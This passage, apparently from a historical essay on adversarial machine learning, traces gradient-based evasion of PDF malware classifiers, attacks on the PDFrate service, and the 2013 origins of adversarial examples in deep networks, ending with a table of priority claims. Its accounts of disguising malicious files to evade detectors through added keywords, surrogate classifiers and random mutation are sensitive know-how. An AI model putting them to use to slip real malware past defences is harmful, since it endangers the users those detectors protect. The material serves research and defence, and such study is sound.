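A step against this gradient moves the input away from malicious training examples and towards legitimate ones. Examples similar to the input have a large value of *k*, so they tend to affect the direction most. The direction changes as the input moves, but the attacker only has to recalculate it. Because the attacker never needs to reverse the transformation, the apparent difficulty of doing so is less of an obstacle.

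The search can still get stuck. Far from all the training examples, every *k* is close to 0, so the RBF score is nearly flat and its gradient gives little guidance. Neural networks have a similar problem. The ones in this study had a single layer of hidden units and produced a score between 0 and 1 by passing a weighted sum *h* through the function

*g* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*h*))

Every part of the gradient then contains the factor *g*(1 − *g*), which is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 but about 0.001 when it is 0.999. When the network scores a file as almost certainly malicious, small changes to the file barely affect the score, and the search stops almost at once. Since *g* always rises with *h*, an attacker who knew the network could avoid this factor by following the gradient of *h* instead. The flatness therefore looks more like an obstacle to this particular search than a real defence.

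Biggio and colleagues dealt with it differently, by adding a second term that they called *mimicry*. The attacker now minimises

*F*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) − (λ/*n*) Σ *k*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*)

where the sum runs over *n* known legitimate samples. In this formula, *k* is again a measure of similarity, *h* is a width that sets how far each sample's pull extends, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Where the score is flat, the second term still draws the input towards legitimate samples. It also keeps the search out of regions with hardly any training data, where the score may mean little. The disadvantage is a less direct route, which may need more changes to reach the same score.

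### Digits and PDF files

They first illustrated the attack on handwritten digits, using a linear SVM trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. Each image had 784 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255. The attacker knew the classifier and could change the grey levels by a total of 5,000, equivalent to turning about 20 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the attack made the classifier misclassify a 3 as a 7, although the altered image looked only slightly like a 7. With mimicry, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The demonstration used only one image, so it does not measure how often the method succeeds.

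The main experiment used 500 malicious PDFs from a public collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues split them at random into equal training and test sets, and averaged the results over five splits. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, with each count capped at 100. Removing an object can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a total of 50. The researchers fixed the false positive rate at 0.5%.

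Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to evade the linear SVM. In most cases, the attack began by adding the same keyword, /Linearized, repeatedly, up to the cap. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, but its false negatives also rose as the attacker added more keywords. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than either SVM because the plain search failed at the outset on many of the files. Mimicry allowed far more files to evade them. It also helped against the RBF SVM at one setting of γ, but it only slowed the attack on the linear SVM.

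All these results assume *perfect knowledge*, in which the attacker has the trained classifier. In the *limited knowledge* version, the attacker knew only the features and the type of classifier. The attacker collected 100 PDFs, labelled them by querying the target, trained a *surrogate classifier* on them, and attacked the surrogate. At least without mimicry, the resulting files evaded the target only slightly less often than those built with perfect knowledge. Using the files' true labels gave similar results, so the attacker did not need to query the target. When an attack built on one classifier succeeds against another, this is called *transfer*. The conditions here favoured transfer, since the surrogate was of the same type as the target and learned from files in the same two collections.

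The RBF SVM's poor performance is compatible with the near-immunity that Šrndić and Laskov reported, because the experiments differed in both features and attack. But it suggests that their figure reflects resistance to one disguise more than the classifier's general robustness. Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment used a training set of only 500 files, which is very small for a malware detector. A larger set might have left fewer regions where the score is unreliable. Their attack altered keyword counts, and although they considered it straightforward to build a PDF with the desired counts, they did not report testing whether altered files still worked. They expected a classifier to be safer, but probably to produce more false positives, if its boundary fitted more tightly around legitimate files.

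### An attack on a detector in use

The following year, Šrndić and Laskov used real files in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) to attack PDFrate, a public online service that scored how likely each submitted PDF was to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest, in which 1,000 decision trees vote on each file. The vote changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attack of Biggio and colleagues could not work on it directly. Šrndić and Laskov instead applied that attack to a surrogate classifier with a smooth score and sent the resulting files to PDFrate. They also tried a simpler attack, which copied the features of 30 legitimate files in turn into each malicious file and kept the version that did best against a classifier on the attacker's computer.

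The features were harder to control than in the earlier experiments. PDFrate used 202 features, and its creators had described 135 of them. The attackers could set 35 freely and increase another 33 by inserting dummy content that PDF readers skip but PDFrate counted. Many features depended on each other, so the finished file often differed from the one the attack had calculated. In one example, the gradient attack calculated a negative file size.

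The attacks still worked against PDFrate, which had originally given the 100 malicious test files scores close to 100%. Knowing only the features, the attackers lowered the median score to about 33%. When they also knew the type of classifier and the training data, they lowered it to about 28%. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledged that PDFrate was an easier target than most commercial products because its creators had published so much about it and did not retrain it regularly. The inserted content would also have been easy to detect for anyone who knew to look for it.

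PDFrate's creators had proposed defending it by adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked against the expected attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against a different one.

Later work cast more doubt on the idea that nonlinear classifiers are immune to evasion. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016), Xu, Qi and Evans attacked PDFrate and Hidost, a detector that Šrndić and Laskov developed from their 2013 design. Their method makes random changes to a malicious file until it finds a version that still behaves maliciously but that the classifier accepts. It found such versions for all 500 malicious files they tried.

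### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

Greater complexity has still not made malware detectors reliably robust. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), including Biggio, trained 30 detectors of Windows malware on the same data and attacked them with changes ranging from a few bytes to several megabytes of added content. Most of the deep neural networks did well at first, but were vulnerable to very small changes or became less accurate on programs collected years later. Detectors that used features designed by experts resisted attacks better and stayed more accurate over time. The ranking partly reflects the choice of attacks, but it is evidence against the idea that complexity alone makes a classifier harder to evade.

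Systems in commercial use have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that changing a few bytes of a file was enough to defeat a system that relied partly on a learned model. However, *Phantomware* (2026) points out that, for some malicious programs, the permitted changes may never produce a working version that evades the detector. The number of successful versions varies greatly between attack methods, so one method's failure does not prove that a program cannot be disguised.

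Modern attacks often change the program itself, using only alterations whose effect on the features is already known. This avoids the mismatch between calculated features and real files. According to *REPLICANT* (2026), adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from disguised malware, is one of the few defences that have consistently improved robustness in experiments. The defence proposed for PDFrate was an early form of this, and its failure against an unexpected attack suggests that how well adversarial training works depends heavily on how varied the training attacks are.

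## Who first reported adversarial examples?

While Biggio and colleagues were working on PDF detectors, a group from Google, New York University and elsewhere was trying to understand what neural networks learn from images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that single units in a network's higher layers are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. They also found that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it imperceptibly, and they called the changed images "adversarial examples".

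One would expect a good image classifier to ignore changes too small to see. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1

Here *x* is the original image, *r* is the change, *f* is the classifier, *l* is the wrong label, and ‖*r*‖₂ is the straight-line distance between the two images. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they minimised

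*c*‖*r*‖ + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

instead. The loss is small when the network confidently assigns the label *l*, and *c* sets the penalty for changing the image. They varied *c* to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. The search used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows the gradient and uses its recent history to choose better steps.

The attack worked on every image tested, against both small digit classifiers and large networks trained on photographs. People could not tell the altered photographs from the originals.

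The altered images also fooled other networks to some extent. In one test, Szegedy and colleagues split a set of training digits in half and trained networks on each half. Images altered to fool a network trained on one half fooled networks trained on the other between 5% and 8% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes by about two-thirds, the rate for altered images rose to between 22% and 50%.

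None of the paper's 13 references is to security research.

### Publication dates

Biggio and colleagues presented their paper at a conference in Prague on 23–27 September 2013. Szegedy and colleagues first posted theirs online on 21 December 2013 and presented it at a conference in Banff in April 2014. Biggio and colleagues published first by just under three months, or by more than six if only conference publication counts. Dates on the preprint server arXiv give the wrong order because the Biggio paper did not appear there until 2017.

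Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls the two discoveries concurrent and notes that Biggio and colleagues published first. Because Goodfellow co-authored the Szegedy paper, this is fairly strong evidence of the publication order. However, publication dates do not settle who had the idea first. Goodfellow's first written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012, and he gives no comparable date for when Biggio's group began.

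### The case for an earlier start

*Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017; journal version 2018), argues that many researchers wrongly date the field from the deep-network result. It credits Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek with the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. It also points to a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments and a workshop series on AI and security that held its tenth meeting in 2017. By 2010, researchers had proposed defences that spread a linear classifier's weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

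The argument above is convincing about the origins of the field, but its claim about the first examples needs a small correction. Dalvi and colleagues themselves described spammers who were already inserting "non-spam" words to fool filters, so a spammer probably produced the first adversarial example before researchers gave the problem a mathematical form.

Biggio and Roli also argue that later researchers rediscovered older methods. One example is the attack that defeated *distillation*, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. The attackers used a surrogate classifier with a smoother score, much as Biggio and colleagues had attacked surrogates in 2013. The other example is the projected gradient attack, which, like the 2013 attack, moves the input back whenever a step leaves the permitted region. Projected gradient descent is a much older optimisation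 method, however, so Biggio and colleagues have priority only for using it to evade classifiers.

Both authors had a stake in the question because they had co-written the 2013 paper. Their timeline counts only peer-reviewed publications, which lengthens their lead over Szegedy and colleagues, but they would be first even without that restriction. They call the two discoveries "parallel" and do not claim that Szegedy's group borrowed from them. They say the two groups started from different premises. Their own group wanted to evade detectors, while Szegedy's wanted to see which features of an image a network used.

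Two of their historical statements do not quite match the original papers. They say the 2013 paper reported the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear learning algorithms. But Biggio and colleagues used a linear SVM in the digit demonstration and attacked nonlinear classifiers only in the PDF experiments. Of the two papers, only Szegedy's showed altered digits fooling nonlinear networks.

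The main algorithm that Dalvi and colleagues proposed recalculates probabilities and does no retraining, so it is inaccurate to say that they based their defence on repeatedly retraining the filter on simulated attacks. They retrain only in the repeated game, where each new model learns from attacked messages with the labels that the previous filter gave them. Modern adversarial training normally uses the correct labels, so even this retraining resembles it only partly.

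In the same repeated game, the simulated spammer planned each attack against a surrogate, a learned copy of the filter, nine years before the PDF experiments did so. Unlike Biggio and colleagues, Dalvi and colleagues did not measure transfer, which is how often attacks planned against a surrogate also fool the original, because the operator had replaced the copied filter by the time the messages arrived.

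### What the deep-network result added

Szegedy and colleagues showed that accurate image classifiers could fail when an image was changed in ways a person would not see. By contrast, anyone can see the twenty words a spammer adds to a message, and the altered digit in the 2013 demonstration was visibly different too. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues had expected their search to alter the background or the structure of the objects, and were surprised by the tiny changes it found. Nothing in the spam or PDF work had predicted that such small changes could cause errors. The result also raised the question, which matters even without an attacker, of whether a network that does well on test images has learned the concepts it appears to have learned.

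A year later, a simple explanation brought the two lines of work closer together. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. They began with a linear score, which changes by

Σ *w*ᵢ η*ᵢ*

when each input value *i* changes by η*ᵢ*. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the best attack changes every value by exactly ε, in the direction that its weight favours. With *n* values and an average weight of size *m*, the score then moves by ε*mn*. Suppose that *m* is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. With 100 values the score moves by only 0.007, but with 100,000 it moves by 7. Thousands of invisible changes add up, just as a few good words do in a spam filter.

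For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the training loss *J*:

*x*′ = *x* + ε sign(∇*J*(*x*))

This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one gradient calculation. It worked on a large photograph classifier at ε = 0.007. It also worked on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, the same digits as in the 2013 demonstration, raising the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Those changes were easy to see, though, because ε was 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range.

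The linear explanation predicts that different models will make similar mistakes, because they learn similar weights from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with digits built to fool a deep network. When a simple linear model also got such a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A model based on RBF units did so 54.3% of the time when it was also wrong. The researchers acknowledged that linearity does not explain all the mistakes that models share.

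If the linear explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing* is broadly right, the spam filters and the image networks failed for related reasons. That supports Biggio and Roli's view that the older work was relevant, but researchers still had to discover that networks with many nonlinear layers were linear enough to fail in this way. Like the Szegedy paper, *Explaining and Harnessing* cites no earlier security research.

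### The smallest change or the highest confidence?

The two groups had different aims, so they searched for different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would fool the classifier, while Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident error they could cause within a fixed limit on the change. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should involve the smallest possible change. They accept that minimal changes are useful for studying a classifier's sensitivity, but argue that a real attacker would rather get safely past the decision threshold.

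In the invented spam filter, four added good words bring the score of "free pills" down to −0.3, so an operator can block the message again by lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.5. A spammer who can add ten words would do better to add all ten, which lowers the score further. The extra margin also helps when the attacker has only a surrogate, whose threshold will not exactly match the target's. Szegedy and colleagues likewise found that larger changes were much more likely to fool a second network.

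Biggio and Roli recommend a *security evaluation curve*, which shows how accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed to change the input more. Their example is the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 kinds of object. One version of the classifier rejected any image whose features lay too far from the training examples. This defence worked against small changes. It failed against larger ones, which made the features of a detergent bottle indistinguishable from those of a real cup, even though the bottle still looked nothing like a cup. A test that used only the smallest changes could have made the defence look effective.

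They overstate the case, however, when they say that smallest-change examples can only provide guarantees against an average amount of change. If a tester knew the true smallest change for every input, they could draw the same curve by plotting the share of inputs whose smallest change falls below each limit, at least for a known and fixed classifier. The tester would not learn how confident the errors could become. Neither kind of search is certain to find the best attack on a nonlinear classifier, so a reassuring curve may only mean that the search failed.

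Deep-learning researchers later raised a broader version of this objection. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-authored, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. A case described by NIST supports this argument. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

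### Older candidates

Biggio and Roli mention an even earlier attack from 2002, in which Matsumoto and colleagues made fake fingers that fooled fingerprint readers. The attack targeted a recognition system at the time of use, but it is a poor candidate for the first adversarial example. A good fake reproduces the ridges of an enrolled finger, so the matching software correctly reports a match. The system fails because the reader can't distinguish the fake from skin.

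Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors are a stronger candidate. The attacker disguises malicious activity as the normal behaviour a detector has learned. Biggio and colleagues named their mimicry term after a 2006 attack of this kind on network traffic. David Wagner and Paolo Soto had already studied such attacks in 2002, against a detector that learned the usual sequences of requests a program makes to the operating system. On a broad definition, this is an evasion attack on a learned system two years before the first spam paper. Their work did not model how the defender should respond.

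Query attacks also have a precedent in research on digital watermarks, hidden patterns that identify an image's owner. In 1998, Jean-Paul Linnartz and Marten van Dijk analysed an attack that starts with an image close to the detector's threshold and repeatedly makes small changes to learn how each pixel affects the detector's output. Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers works in much the same way. However, the watermark detector applied a fixed secret pattern and was not trained on examples.

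Researchers had used gradients to change inputs even earlier. Around 1990, Jörg Kindermann and Alexander Linden "inverted" neural networks by adjusting the input, instead of the weights, until the network produced a chosen output. They wanted to understand what the networks had learned, and the result did not have to stay close to a real input. Biggio and colleagues say their gradient attack was inspired by a method for interpreting classifiers that Polina Golland published in 2002. Both 2013 discoveries therefore owe something to attempts to understand classifiers, though only one of the two groups was trying to understand them.

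### Who was first at what

The answer depends on which achievement one has in mind.

| Achievement | Best-supported answer | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model of a classifier and an attacker who responds to it | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Mimicry attacks on learned detectors are older |
| Query attack on a learned classifier, with proven limits on queries and cost | Lowd and Meek, 2005 | A similar attack on watermark detectors dates from 1998 |
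| Gradient-based evasion of nonlinear classifiers | Biggio and colleagues, September 2013 | Shown on PDF features; the neural networks had one hidden layer |
| Adversarial examples against deep networks | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 | Work was under way by 2012 |
| Image changes that people cannot see | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 | No earlier rival among the works discussed here |
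| Measured transfer to a classifier of the same type, trained on other data | Biggio and colleagues, September 2013 | Dalvi and colleagues used a surrogate in 2004 without measuring transfer |
| Measured transfer between networks of different designs | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 | Often weak for the smallest changes |

Later accounts differ mainly because they concern different rows of this table. In November 2014, the presenter of *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* was already introducing the deep-network paper to a university reading group as the first paper on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits it more narrowly with the first attack on deep image classifiers, and *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) with the first imperceptible changes that mislead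 a neural network. Both narrower claims hold up. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) credits Dalvi and colleagues with the field's first publication and Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial examples".

The 2025 NIST taxonomy comes closest to the division in the table. It credits the spam researchers with showing that adversarial examples exist for linear classifiers, and describes the gradient methods of Biggio and Szegedy as independent discoveries in 2013. It also lists a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li as an early instance of evasion, but that paper is about learning from training examples that an adversary may have corrupted, so it belongs to the history of poisoning attacks.
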